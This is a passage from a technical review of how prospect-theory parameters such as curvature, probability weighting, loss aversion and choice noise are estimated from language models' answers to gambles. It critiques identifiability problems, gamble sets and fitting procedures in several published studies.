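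*Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments* (Cavagnaro, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013) developed this approach to distinguish between theories of risky choice and studied it in simulations. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020) applied a related method to six theories in experiments. The same approach can estimate parameters within one theory, as *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* does for the rate at which rewards lose value with delay. Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013) proposed an adaptive method for measuring preferences about both risk and time.

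All of these calculations rely on the model. The $500 question is informative only if α and φ are the same at $1,000 as at $50. If they are not, the algorithm may assign high probability to the wrong answer. Olschewski and colleagues recommend their fixed set to researchers who do not want to make such assumptions.

Adaptive design shortens sessions, which is its main attraction in human studies but matters little for a language model. It is still useful because gambles that reveal one chooser's α can be almost uninformative about another's, as Sloman and colleagues found. But Walasek and Stewart warned that choosers who see different gambles are hard to compare. With language models, researchers can easily avoid this problem by running the adaptive search on each model, combining the selected gambles, and giving the combined set to every model.

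### Putting values on a common scale

To weaken the trade-off between φ and α, Wilcox's contextual utility (2011) divides each difference in value by the range of values in the pair:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−φ[V(A) − V(B)]/[v(x_max) − v(x_min)])),

where x_max and x_min are the largest and smallest payoffs that either option offers.

The contextual rule has a large effect on what φ means. In the earlier example with a lottery that pays 80 or 20, at φ = 1, a chooser with α = 0.8 took the lottery 68% of the time and one with α = 1.2 took it 99% of the time. Under the contextual rule with φ = 22.5, both take it 68% of the time, so the same φ now means about the same consistency for both.

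The rule also prevents the reversal in Apesteguia and Ballester's choice between a sure $5 and a gamble for $60. With the contextual rule and φ = 10, the share of gamble choices falls steadily as α decreases, from 50% at α = 0.815 to 34% at 0.55, 14% at 0.25 and 8% at 0.1. Switching from dollars to cents no longer changes the choice probabilities, because it multiplies the difference and the range by the same factor.

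Olschewski and colleagues tested four other ways of standardizing values. One rescales all the expected utilities in the gamble set to run from 0 to 1, and another does the same to the payoffs. A third converts each option's value back into money before comparing the options. The fourth divides the difference between the two options' values by the spread of those values. Every method nearly eliminated the correlation between the estimates of α and φ. With 180 choices from the switching set, standardizing cut the average error in φ from 40% to 14%.

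None of the four made α more accurate overall, and some made it less accurate. A weaker correlation between two estimates doesn't mean that both have become precise, and here nearly all of the improvement was in φ. Improving the gambles is more useful if the aim is mainly to measure a language model's curvature, while standardizing matters more for a claim that one language model chooses more consistently than another.

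Changing the scale also changes the assumptions about how the chooser decides. *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk* fitted human choices with the ordinary rule, contextual utility and Luce's ratio rule, and found that such assumptions can lead to significantly different conclusions about people's risk preferences. With a power value function, contextual utility predicts that multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the choice shares unchanged, whereas the ordinary rule predicts more decisive choices. A researcher can test this on a language model by offering it the same pairs of gambles with all payoffs multiplied by different amounts.

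### Borrowing information from other choosers

Hierarchical estimation fits many choosers at once and assumes that their parameters come from a common distribution, which the data also determine. The estimate for each chooser is then a compromise. In the simplest case, if m is the estimate from one person's choices, s is its standard error, and the population has mean μ and standard deviation τ, the compromise is

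(m/s² + μ/τ²)/(1/s² + 1/τ²).

Suppose that λ has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the population, and one person's choices alone give an estimate of 2.1. If the standard error of that estimate is 0.6, the combined estimate is 1.62, because the choices provide little information about λ. If the standard error is 0.1, the combined estimate is 2.04.

The same principle helps on a ridge, where different combinations of parameters fit someone's choices almost equally well. It is sensible to favor a combination that is common among other people. Murphy and ten Brincke (2018) used population information this way in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*. They report that individual estimates became significantly more reliable than under other common methods.

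Hierarchical fitting also makes richer models practical. Balcombe and Fraser (2025) point out in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods* that prospect theory quickly becomes weakly identified as its functions become more flexible, and that researchers often respond by imposing restrictions with little justification. Their model lets the value function bend differently near zero, so a person can seek risk in mixed gambles with low stakes. It also allows different amounts of noise for gains, losses and mixed gambles.

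The least flexible version gave an exponent above 1 for losses, which conflicts with the usual claim that people seek risk when facing losses, while the more flexible versions gave values at or below 1. Balcombe and Fraser also found that choices between gains were more predictable than other choices. This casts doubt on the assumption that φ is the same for gains and losses, which one would need to separate λ from φ with Ge and colleagues' gambles.

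The main objection is that the prior may determine the estimates where the data do not, a concern Spektor and Kellen (2018) raised about models whose parameters trade off. Suppose data from the loss-only gambles establish only that φλ = 2. One researcher starts with a prior for λ centred on 2, with 95% of it between 1.1 and 3.6, and a much vaguer prior for φ centred on 1. The fitted λ is 2.0, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.5. Another researcher uses an equally narrow prior for λ centred on 1 and gets an estimate of 1.06, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.9. Each interval is almost a copy of the prior, though on its own it would look informative. Researchers can detect this problem by comparing the interval before and after fitting, or by repeating the fit with a different prior.

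The objection is more serious for language models. People in an experiment are plausibly a sample from some population, but it is not obvious what population a language model comes from. Few models are available, many share training data or are versions of one another, and only some calculate expected values. Pooling them could pull the estimates for an expected-value maximiser towards those for more loss-averse models. A prior based on human estimates would be worse, because it could bias the results towards human loss aversion.

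There is also less to gain from hierarchical estimation with language models, because it helps most when each chooser has made few choices, and a language model can make thousands. For any parameter that those choices determine well, s is small and pooling changes almost nothing. Pooling matters only along the remaining ridges, where the estimate depends most on the assumption of a common population. A more defensible use is to pool across different wordings of the same gambles given to one language model. The population is then the set of wordings, and τ measures how much the parameters vary between them.

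### Testing the estimation procedure as a whole

Methods that produce a distribution for each parameter need a stricter check than comparing one estimate with one true value. Simulation-based calibration tests whether those distributions have the right amount of uncertainty.

1. Draw a complete set of parameter values from the prior.
2. Simulate choices from those values on the actual gamble set.
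3. Fit the model to the simulated choices and take, say, 99 independent draws of each parameter from the resulting posterior distribution.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws fall below the true value. This count, the rank, can be anything from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat the process 1,000 times and plot the ranks for each parameter.

If the procedure works, every rank is equally likely and should come up about ten times, because the true value and the 99 draws all have the same distribution given the simulated choices. Too many ranks near both 0 and 99 mean the intervals are too narrow, since the true value often lies outside them. Too many in the middle mean the intervals are too wide, and too many near 99 alone mean the estimates tend to be too low. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* used a simpler, related test, counting how often 90% intervals missed the true value.

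A procedure can pass the rank check even when the data provide little information about a parameter. In the loss-only example, a correct Bayesian fit would produce even ranks for λ because its intervals would reflect the uncertainty in the prior. The researcher therefore also has to check how much the data narrowed the distribution, and in this example the variance of ln λ falls by only 8%. A useful gamble set would reduce it by far more across the whole range of true values.

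Simulation-based calibration needs no human subjects and no population to sample from, so it applies to language models unchanged. The difficult part is the first step, choosing the prior. A prior that covers only typical human values would exclude a chooser with α, γ and λ all close to 1 and a very high φ, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues would expect from most language models that are allowed to reason.

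## Can the gamble sets given to language models recover known parameters?

A gamble set for language models should at least be able to identify an expected-value maximiser, because the models may calculate expected values. Wang and colleagues disabled reasoning in the open models specifically to prevent this. Most of the sets in use come from research on people, who choose differently. Apart from Wang and colleagues' bootstrap, the studies describe no simulations of choosers with known parameters in their methods. Even without simulations, we can use the payoffs to work out which choosers would give the same answers.

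### Where the Tanaka lists cross

In the version of the Tanaka lotteries that Wang and colleagues used, the safer option in the first list pays $40 with a 30% chance and $10 otherwise. The riskier option pays a prize with a 10% chance and $5 otherwise, and the prize grows from $68 to $1,700 over 14 rows. In the second list, the safer option pays $40 with a 90% chance and $30 otherwise, while the riskier one pays between $54 and $130 with a 70% chance and $5 otherwise.

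A chooser without noise switches to the riskier option once the prize is large enough. The table shows the prize at which each of six choosers would be indifferent, calculated with Prelec's one-parameter weighting function.

| α | γ | Indifferent in the first list at | Indifferent in the second list at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $127 | $85 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | $132 | $66 |
| 1 | 1 | $145 | $53.57 |
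| 0.5 | 0.9 | $324 | $66 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | $99 | $66 |
| 2 | 1.6 | $144 | $44 |

The first three choosers all turn down the gamble in the first list when the prize is $125 and take it at $150, so their answers to that list are identical. Their parameters lie on a ridge along which α and γ rise together. A higher γ lowers the weight of a 10% chance, and a higher α offsets this by raising the value of the large prize.

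The ridge for the second list slopes the other way. A higher γ raises the weight of a 70% chance, so α has to fall to keep the switch in the same place. The three choosers who are indifferent at $66 all turn down $65 and take $68, although their α ranges from 0.5 to 0.8.

The two ridges cross near α = γ = 0.7. A chooser who switches at the seventh row of both lists must have an α between roughly 0.63 and 0.74 and a γ between roughly 0.66 and 0.76. This is good precision for two answers, if the one-parameter weighting function is right.

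An expected-value maximiser's parameters are much harder to recover. In the second list, the safer option is worth $39 on average and the riskier one $39.30 even in the first row, so this chooser takes the riskier option all 14 times. These choices show only that the chooser would switch below $54. The last chooser in the table, with an α of 2, also takes the riskier option in every row of the second list and switches at the seventh row of the first list. This chooser is very attracted to large prizes but very pessimistic about small chances, and the two tendencies happen to cancel out.

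The third list, which is meant to measure λ, does not separate these two choosers either. Each row offers two gambles, each with an even chance of a gain or a loss. In the first row, the safer gamble has a gain of $25 or a loss of $4, and the riskier one has a gain of $30 or a loss of $21. The second row is the same except that the safer gamble's gain is $4. A chooser with an α of 1 takes the riskier gamble in the first row only if λ is below 0.29 (5/17), and in the second row only if λ is below 1.53 (26/17). The thresholds in the other five rows are 1.71, 2.42, 3.63, 4.83 and 9.67.

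An expected-value maximiser takes the safer gamble in the first row and the riskier one in the other six, so the list puts λ between 0.29 and 1.53. Someone who weighs losses a third as much as gains would give the same seven answers as someone who weighs them one and a half times as much. If the chooser with an α of 2 also has a λ of 1, all 35 of its answers match the expected-value maximiser's.

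These thresholds suit a typical human λ of about 2, but they leave a wide gap around 1. Repeating the first row with the safer gamble's gain lowered from $25 to $20, $15 and $10 would add thresholds at 0.59, 0.88 and 1.18. Adding a $48 prize to the second list would separate the two choosers who now give identical answers, because the expected-value maximiser would turn it down and the other would take it.

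### The cost of fixing φ at 1

Noise in real choices adds information, because two choosers who prefer the same option may still choose it at different rates. But those rates depend on φ, which Wang and colleagues fixed at 1.

Suppose a language model takes the $1,700 gamble in the last row of the first list 88% of the time. With no probability weighting, either α = 0.5 and φ = 1 or α = 1 and φ = 0.013 would produce this rate. The first pair describes a risk-averse, moderately consistent chooser, while the second describes a risk-neutral chooser so inconsistent that it takes the gamble only 88% of the time despite an average advantage of $155.50. The model's choices in the other rows can distinguish between the two pairs.

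| Riskier option's prize | α = 0.5, φ = 1 | α = 1, φ = 0.013 |
|---|---|---|
| First list, $68 | 22% | 47% |
| First list, $300 | 41% | 55% |
| First list, $1,000 | 74% | 75% |
| First list, $1,700 | 88% | 88% |
| Second list, $130 | 92% | 67% |

With 256 answers per row, the first and last rows of the table would easily be enough to tell curvature from noise. The Tanaka lotteries can therefore separate the two for choosers like these, if the researcher estimates φ.

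If φ is fixed at 1, the fit cannot describe the second chooser correctly. Suppose a researcher knew that chooser's exact choice rates in all 28 rows of the first two lists and fitted only α and γ. The best fit would be roughly α = 0.35 and γ = 0.65. A careless chooser who is risk-neutral and does not distort probabilities would therefore appear to be strongly risk-averse and to overweight small chances, much as people do. More data would not help, because the exact choice rates are already what unlimited data would give.

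This casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' estimates of α, which all lie between 0.43 and 0.60 in the baseline condition. With φ at 1 and no probability weighting, a model with an α of 0.8 would almost never refuse the $600 gamble in the first list. A model that often refuses it will therefore get a lower α, whether the refusals come from risk aversion or random error. How much of the curvature comes from fixing φ at 1 is unknown, but refitting the same 8,960 choices with φ free would show this and take little work.

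The restriction also explains how λ can have such a narrow interval. Qwen2.5-32B's estimate of 1.21 falls between the first two thresholds, 0.20 and 1.38 at its α of about 0.6, so the precision must come from the choice rates. If a chooser with that α picks the riskier gamble in the second row of the third list 59% of the time, the implied λ is 1.20 when φ is 1, 1.02 when φ is 0.5, and 1.29 when φ is 2. The published interval, 1.13 to 1.30, leaves out this uncertainty about φ.

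### Fifty-six prospects and no mixed gamble

The other popular set is the 56 gambles from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, 28 with only gains and 28 with only losses. They cover probabilities from 1% to 99% and amounts up to $400, and many have two different non-zero payoffs, which helps separate curvature from weighting.

They cannot identify λ, however. The chooser states a certainty equivalent for each gamble, so if a gamble loses x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, the equivalent sure loss c satisfies

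λc^α = λ[y^α + w(p)(x^α − y^α)].

λ cancels when a gamble with no gains is compared with a sure loss. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates of α and γ, a 50% chance of losing $100 is as bad as a sure loss of about $41, whether λ is 0.5, 2.25 or 10. In the choice data discussed earlier, λ at least appeared in a product with φ.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted prospect theory to certainty equivalents from 56 gambles. They showed each model a gamble, told it the expected value, and asked whether it would accept each of seven sure amounts instead. Of nine language models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo switched between accepting and rejecting consistently enough for the analysis. Each of these two answered every question 100 times.

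Neither model distorted probabilities for gains. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo distorted them more than people do, but its answers about losses were less stable and sometimes contradicted its stated strategy. Ross and colleagues also reported that the models were less loss-averse than people.

Whether the data support that last finding depends on the gambles. Ross and colleagues say their gambles included gains, losses, and mixtures of the two, but they do not list the gambles. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley and colleagues (2025) suspect that the 56 gambles were Tversky and Kahneman's. They point out that the estimates were far less precise for λ than for the other parameters, as one would expect if λ had no effect on the fit.

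*LLM economicus?* adds to the suspicion by saying, in a remark about prompting, that risk aversion usually comes from gains and "loss aversion is inferred from losses". Choices among losses reveal the curvature and weighting for losses, but measuring loss aversion requires comparing losses with gains. None of this is proof, but a list of the gambles would resolve the question. The fit statistics can't resolve it, because if λ cancels, every value of λ gives the same R². The reported R² was 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-4 Turbo.

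### How a starting value can become an estimate

A fitting program returns a number even for an unidentified parameter, because it starts with a guess for every parameter and then adjusts the guesses to reduce the error. Many programs base each adjustment on how steeply the error changes with that parameter. If λ has no effect on the error, that slope is zero and λ stays at its initial guess.

Hartley and colleagues used a different method, Nelder–Mead, which keeps a small cluster of trial points and repeatedly replaces the worst one. With this method, an unidentified λ can drift as the other parameters improve, but nothing draws it towards a particular value, so its final value depends on the starting point.

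The search started at Tversky and Kahneman's medians, including a λ of 2.25. With only the original 56 gambles, the program could have returned a λ close to 2.25, which would have looked like evidence that the language model had human loss aversion. Running the search again from a λ of 0.5 would have exposed the problem, because the second estimate would have been different but fit equally well.

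Hartley and colleagues avoided this problem by adding as many mixed gambles as there were gambles in the original set. They took them from choices13k, a large collection of gambles that people have answered. They asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and then state the least favourable sure amount it would accept instead of each gamble, and ran the procedure 15 times.

For the original 56 gambles, GPT-4o's median answers were almost identical to the expected values. For the mixed gambles, α was slightly below 1 and the 95% intervals for all the other parameters, including λ, contained 1.

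This result is more convincing because the search started from human values. λ began at 2.25 and finished near 1, so its estimate must reflect the data rather than the starting value. α's small departure from 1 is less certain, because α began at 0.88 and a search that stopped a little early would leave it below 1. Restarting α from 1.2 would be a good check.

Certainty equivalents also work much better than the Tanaka lists for an expected-value maximiser. Consider an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50. A chooser with α = λ = 1 and no probability weighting values it at $25, and one with a λ of 1.2 values it at $20. One exact answer is enough to tell them apart, while the seven rows of the third Tanaka list cannot distinguish a λ of 0.3 from a λ of 1.5. The drawback is that a model may calculate the expected value when asked for a price but use another method when picking an option.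 Hartley and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of response.

They also gave GPT-4o prompts describing different personalities. Higher openness went with a higher α for gains (a correlation of 0.63) and a lower λ (−0.55). Both changes make most mixed gambles more attractive, so part of this pattern could be a single change in behaviour that the fit split between the two parameters. Agreeableness is harder to explain this way, because its correlation was −0.68 with λ and only 0.04 with α. A simulation using the same gambles would show how strongly errors in the two estimates are correlated.

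### A value in dollars and a value in utility

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, adapted Ross and colleagues' questions to test whether two small open models could take on the risk attitudes of 400 invented people. When asked directly, Llama-3-8B classified 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving. But the prospect-theory estimates hardly differed between the sexes. For both men and women, λ was about 0.5 with Llama and about 1.03 with OLMo-2-7B.

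There is a problem with how they define these estimates. Their equations compare the model's certainty equivalent, in dollars, with the gamble's prospect-theory value, without first converting that value back into dollars. In a loss-only gamble λ then no longer cancels, but it no longer measures loss aversion either. Suppose a model treats a 50% chance of losing $100 as exactly as bad as losing $50. With no weighting, the equations require

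50 = λ · 0.5 · 100^β,

where β is the exponent for losses. So λ must be 0.63 if β is 1.1, and 1.58 if β is 0.9. Here λ is simply a conversion factor between utility and dollars, and the gamble contains no gain with which to compare the loss.

The published estimates show the trade-off that this predicts. Across the four age groups, a higher β always goes with a lower λ in both models. Liu and colleagues then trained the models to match each person's risk attitude and compared the estimates before and after training for four types of person. In all eight comparisons, β and λ moved in opposite directions. They count these as improvements in two parameters, but a single movement along a ridge would produce the same pattern. The training may well have changed how the models respond to losses, but these estimates cannot show whether it changed loss aversion.

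### When every chance is 50%

Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg's *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* includes mixed gambles, but every gamble in its choice task has a 50% chance of each outcome. In the main study, each of nine language models made 90 choices in each of 30 simulated runs. A third of the choices were between a mixed gamble and a sure £0. The rest were between a chance of a gain and a smaller sure gain, or between a chance of a loss and a smaller sure loss. Half of these sure amounts were within 20% of the gamble's expected value, so many of the choices were close for an expected-value maximiser.

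When every gamble has a 50% chance, no amount of data can reveal the shape of the weighting function, and the researcher has to assume a weight for that chance. Marks and Vollberg left weighting out, which sets the weight at 0.5. Suppose a chooser has linear values but gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.421, as Tversky and Kahneman's median for gains implies. This chooser values an even chance of £10 at £4.21 and an even chance of £5 at £2.11. A model without weighting fits these values exactly with an α of 0.80. Varying the stakes does not help, because the chooser always values the gamble at 42.1% of the prize. Only changes in consistency as the stakes vary could hint at the error, and whether they do depends on the choice rule.

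The mixed gambles have a similar tie. If the chooser is indifferent between £0 and an even chance of gaining G or losing L, then G^α = λL^β, where α is now the exponent for gains and β the exponent for losses. Taking logarithms gives

α ln G = ln λ + β ln L.

Multiplying α, β and ln λ by the same number leaves every point of indifference unchanged. The mixed gambles therefore determine how much gain the chooser demands for a given loss, but λ itself only through the pattern of noise in the choices.

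The last column of the table gives the gain that would just make up for an equally likely loss of £10, calculated using Marks and Vollberg's estimates from the mixed gambles.

| Language model | α, gains | β, losses | λ | Gain that offsets a £10 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.967 | 0.911 | 1.192 | £10.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.338 | 0.336 | 1.044 | £11.20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.917 | 0.892 | 1.080 | £10.21 |
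| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.631 | 1.075 | £10.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.387 | 0.383 | 1.046 | £10.97 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.512 | 0.503 | 1.028 | £10.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.222 | 0.220 | 1.027 | £11.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.880 | £4.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.441 | 0.306 | 1.585 | £14.04 |

Claude's λ is higher than Gemini's, which suggests more loss aversion, but at £10 Gemini's choices imply a 12% premium and Claude's only 5%. The order differs because Gemini's low exponents make a fairly large premium in pounds small in utility. With the same indifference points but an α of 0.967, Gemini's λ would be 1.13. The amounts in pounds are the better basis for comparing models because they do not depend on this scaling. They are still only as reliable as the fit, and Maverick's choices fit prospect theory so poorly that its £14.04 means little.

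The finding that most of these models have a λ close to 1 is more secure than any individual value. If a chooser is indifferent when the gain equals the loss, and the two exponents are equal, then λ is 1 whatever the curvature. Small departures from 1 are less secure, because differences in weighting can produce them. If a chooser had no loss aversion but had Tversky and Kahneman's median weights for a 50% chance, a fit that ignores probability weighting would give an apparent λ of 0.454/0.421, or 1.08. Kimi K2.5's estimate from all its choices is 1.07, with an interval from 1.058 to 1.083. That interval excludes 1, but it does not rule out a λ of 1 combined with slightly different weights for gains and losses.

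Marks and Vollberg do not interpret λ from choices that involve only gains or only losses. They also warn that in a fit to all the choices with a single φ, λ partly reflects how consistent the choices among losses are compared with those among gains. This may be one reason why Kimi K2.5's λ rises from 1.046 in the fit to mixed gambles to 1.070 in the fit to all gambles, although the second fit also uses a single exponent for gains and losses.

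Choices with almost no noise can also produce misleadingly narrow intervals. In Marks and Vollberg's second study, which presented the gambles as stock trades, three of the six sets of choices were identical, and all three gave a λ of 1.106 with an interval from 1.101 to 1.115. The models never took a gamble whose gain equalled its loss. The next larger gain available was always at least 11% above the loss, so if α is 1, any λ between 1 and 1.11 explains the choices. The interval is narrow because nearly every resample contains the same pattern, so the program estimates nearly the same value each time. Marks and Vollberg put these estimates in parentheses and advise readers not to cite them.

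### Seven mixed gambles

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* reports that Qwen2.5-32B played a gambling game 100 times in each of 56 configurations. However, the paper describes combining seven amounts with four probabilities for gains, four for losses and one for mixed gambles, which makes 63. It estimates parameters from certainty equivalents, so λ cancels in the loss-only gambles and can be estimated only from the seven mixed ones. Because these all use the same probability, they cannot separate λ from the relative weights of gains and losses.

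Under a neutral prompt, λ was 1.542. When the prompt gave the model a male or a female identity, the values in both cases were exactly 0.800 for λ, 0.600 for the loss exponent, and 0.700 for the loss weighting parameter. The paper presents this agreement as evidence that gender labels do not affect the model's preferences in the game.

Three round numbers that agree to the third decimal place in two separate fits are more likely to be limits or starting values of the search than real estimates. The neutral prompt's weighting parameter for losses, 0.800, is also suspiciously round. The weighting parameters for gains, 0.969 and 0.970 for the two identities, look more like real results. The search settings would show whether the loss estimates ever moved. Until someone checks them, the fall in λ from 1.542 to 0.800 is poor evidence that adding a name made the model less loss-averse.

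## Do repeated samples and nearly deterministic choices help?

Asking a language model the same question thousands of times makes each choice share more precise, but it doesn't make up for a small gamble set. Wang and colleagues asked about each of their 35 pairs 256 times, and only cost stopped them from asking 10,000 times. Near 50%, the standard error of a choice share is about three percentage points with 256 answers and half a point with 10,000. Even with unlimited repetition, 35 pairs would provide only 35 exact choice probabilities.

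### Repeats and new problems

Asking every question n times multiplies the Fisher information matrix by n, so every standard error shrinks by a factor of √n, but the correlations between the estimates stay the same. For the two problems from Olschewski and colleagues, the estimates of α and φ have a correlation of −0.9999 whether each question is asked once or a million times. If the true values are α = 0.8 and φ = 0.12, estimating α with a standard error of 10% would take about 340,000 answers.

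Adding a third problem, a choice between $500 for certain and a 50% chance of $1,000, weakens the correlation to −0.87. About 250 answers, spread evenly over the three problems, then give the same 10% standard error, provided that φ is the same at every stake. The new problem helps because α and φ affect its log-odds in a different ratio than in the other two problems.

Repeating a lopsided choice adds especially little information. If a model picks one option with probability P, the information in one answer is proportional to P(1 − P), so a choice that goes one way 99.9% of the time provides about 1/250 as much as an even one. Buchanan and Foster therefore recommend starting with a broad set of questions, then concentrating on pairs the model finds almost equally good. In their study, they asked every closed model the same questions to keep the results comparable, but they spread the answers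 across 400 pairs of portfolios in both orders, with 20 answers to each.

### When every answer is the same

Language models that reason before answering often make the same choice every time they are given the same problem. The three problems that Ge and colleagues used show how this affects the parameter estimates.

| Problem | Option A | Option B | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
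| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

An expected-value maximiser always answers A, A and B. Suppose a researcher sets α and γ to 1, divides the payoffs in each problem by the largest one, and estimates φ. The log-likelihood of one round of answers is −0.74 at φ = 100, −0.027 at φ = 1,000 and practically zero at φ = 10,000. It keeps rising as φ increases, so φ has no maximum-likelihood estimate. Statisticians call this complete separation. A fitting program will report either the limit of its search range or the value at which it stopped.

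If a model always gives the same answer, more samples raise the lower limit on φ but never set an upper limit. When ten out of ten answers are the same, the log-odds of that answer are at least 1.05 with 95% confidence. The lower limit rises to 4.4 with 256 identical answers and 8.1 with 10,000.

The choices also no longer give graded information about α and γ, only inequalities. For example, choosing A in problem 1 implies that w(0.33) · 100^α > w(0.34) · 96^α. The table shows which values of α satisfy all three inequalities under Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, which Ge and colleagues also used.

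| γ | Values of α that give the answers A, A, B |
|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 0.73 to 1.24 |
| 1.16 | 0.87 to 1.48 |
| 1.50 | 1.18 to 1.97 |

A chooser who goes by expected value therefore gives the same answers as one with α = 1.9 and γ = 1.5, who values large prizes more than proportionally and underweights small probabilities. Framing the problems as losses reverses every answer but leads to the same inequalities, because λ cancels out. Repeating the problems a million times would not narrow any of the ranges in the table.

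Deterministic choices can still be excellent data if the questions vary. A chooser without noise has to answer each question only once, while a noisy one would have to answer it many times. Ten questions, each halving the remaining range, are therefore enough to find a noiseless chooser's certainty equivalent for a coin toss for $100 to within ten cents. Separating α from the weights would still take other gambles, but φ would no longer complicate the estimates.

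This matters more as language models improve. In the gambling task of *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble 94% to nearly 100% of the time when it had the higher expected value.

### Two fits to the same choices

Ge and colleagues gave their three problems to 20 language models and 360 people. They framed each problem once as a gain and once as a loss, and either stated the probabilities or showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. With two option orders and three instructions about explaining the answer, each language model was asked 324 questions, ten times each. Asking each question 50 times instead made little qualitative difference.

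The language models formed two groups. Those trained in mathematical reasoning mostly chose as an expected-value maximiser would. The conversational models were much more sensitive to the order of the options, whether the problem was about gains or losses, and whether they were asked for an explanation.

Prospect theory does not account for option order or explanations, so when the prompt stated the probabilities, each language model's answers amounted to 60 repeats of each of six problems. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of the theory to these choices by minimising the squared error in the predicted shares. Both versions have four parameters, restricted during fitting to values between 0.01 and 1,000. One uses α, γ, λ and a single φ. The other omits λ and uses separate φ values for gains and losses.

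Without mixed gambles, these versions are equivalent. In the version with λ, φ corresponds to the other version's φ for gains, and φλ corresponds to its φ for losses, because φ and λ affect loss choices only through their product. The best-fitting α and γ should therefore be the same in both versions. The table shows the search results, with φλ as the sensitivity to losses in the version with λ.

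| Choices | Version | α | γ | Sensitivity, gains | Sensitivity, losses | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, stated probabilities | With λ | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 32 | 0.004 |
| | Two φs | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.1, stated probabilities | With λ | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.002 |
| | Two φs | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 | 0.001 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, histories | With λ | 1.25 | 1.00 | 4.80 | 1.30 | 0.020 |
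| | Two φs | 1.25 | 0.99 | 4.80 | 1.29 | 0.020 |

For Olmo, the two versions agree, as they should. For GPT-5.1, one version estimates risk seeking (α = 1.33) and the other risk aversion (α = 0.87) from the same choices. Both pairs of values fall within the ranges the inequalities allow.

The estimates of α and γ probably differ between the versions because very different parameter combinations fit these few problems almost equally well, and each search ended at a different one. Ge and colleagues suggest instead that the tie between φ and λ distorted α and γ in the version with λ. That can't be the reason, because the gain choices determine φ, the loss choices then determine φλ, and renaming a parameter doesn't change how well the model can fit. The search limits also differ slightly between the versions, but too little to explain the estimates for people.

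The estimates for people show that a single parameter can be misleading on its own. At γ = 0.13, the weighting function gives a 10% chance more weight than a 20% chance, which is absurd as a description of people. Yet the printed values of the two fits imply that nearly the same share of people would take the gamble in problem 2, 38% in one fit and about 36% in the other. A φ of 0.49 and a φ of 96 can describe nearly the same amount of wavering because the second fit's α and γ make the two options almost equal in value.

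The two fits differ in their predictions about losses. When the choice is between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500, the first fit predicts that nearly everyone would gamble, and the second predicts that half would. At least one of these predictions must be wrong by 25 percentage points or more. The published errors on held-out choices do not reveal this, since they are 0.004 for both fits.

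### Estimates that come from the search limits

The estimates of both λ and φ reached 1,000 for five reasoning-trained models. A λ of 1,000 shows only that a model's choices about losses hardly varied, not that a one-dollar loss counts a thousand times as much as a one-dollar gain.

The limit on φ also affects α and γ. In the version with two φs, five of the six Olmo reasoning models, including intermediate training checkpoints, had identical estimates of 1.33 for α, 1.16 for γ and 1,000 for both φs. Once φ reaches its limit, the search can reduce the remaining error only by choosing α and γ to widen the gap between the options' values in the problems where that gap is smallest. Values of 1.33 and 1.16 do that for problems 1 and 3. This assumes that the fitting procedure rescales payoffs within each problem, which is the reading that reproduces the small errors. Anyone who always chose the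 higher average payoff could get the same estimates, so the estimates reveal little about Olmo.

Fixing φ at 1 is worse. In that fit, GPT-5.1's α rose to 338, which makes a $96 prize worth about a millionth as much as a $100 prize.

The confidence intervals do not make these estimates more reliable. Ge and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets from each fitted model, with 20 choices per problem, and refitted the model to each data set. GPT-5.1's intervals were 1.28 to 1.35 for α and 1.14 to 1.22 for γ, which exclude its own estimates of 0.87 and 0.81. The refits evidently converged on the other solution. Claude Haiku 4.5's φ for gains was 221, with an interval from 221 to 221. Twenty noisy choices per problem cannot determine φ that precisely. Most likely, each refit started at the original estimate and left φ unchanged. The people's interval for α, 0.32 to 3.59, gives a better idea of how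 little can be learned from the three problems.

The payoff histories worked better for some of the models. Each problem came with eight randomly generated histories, whose frequencies differed slightly. GPT-5.1's near-perfect correlation with the fit's predictions suggests that the fit used those frequencies. If it did, the histories acted as 24 different problems. GPT-5.1's estimates were 1.01 for α (interval 0.99 to 1.03) and 0.99 for γ (interval 0.96 to 1.02), and DeepSeek-R1's were almost the same. A chooser that calculates averages should produce these values, and the extra variety is the obvious reason that the fit could find them.

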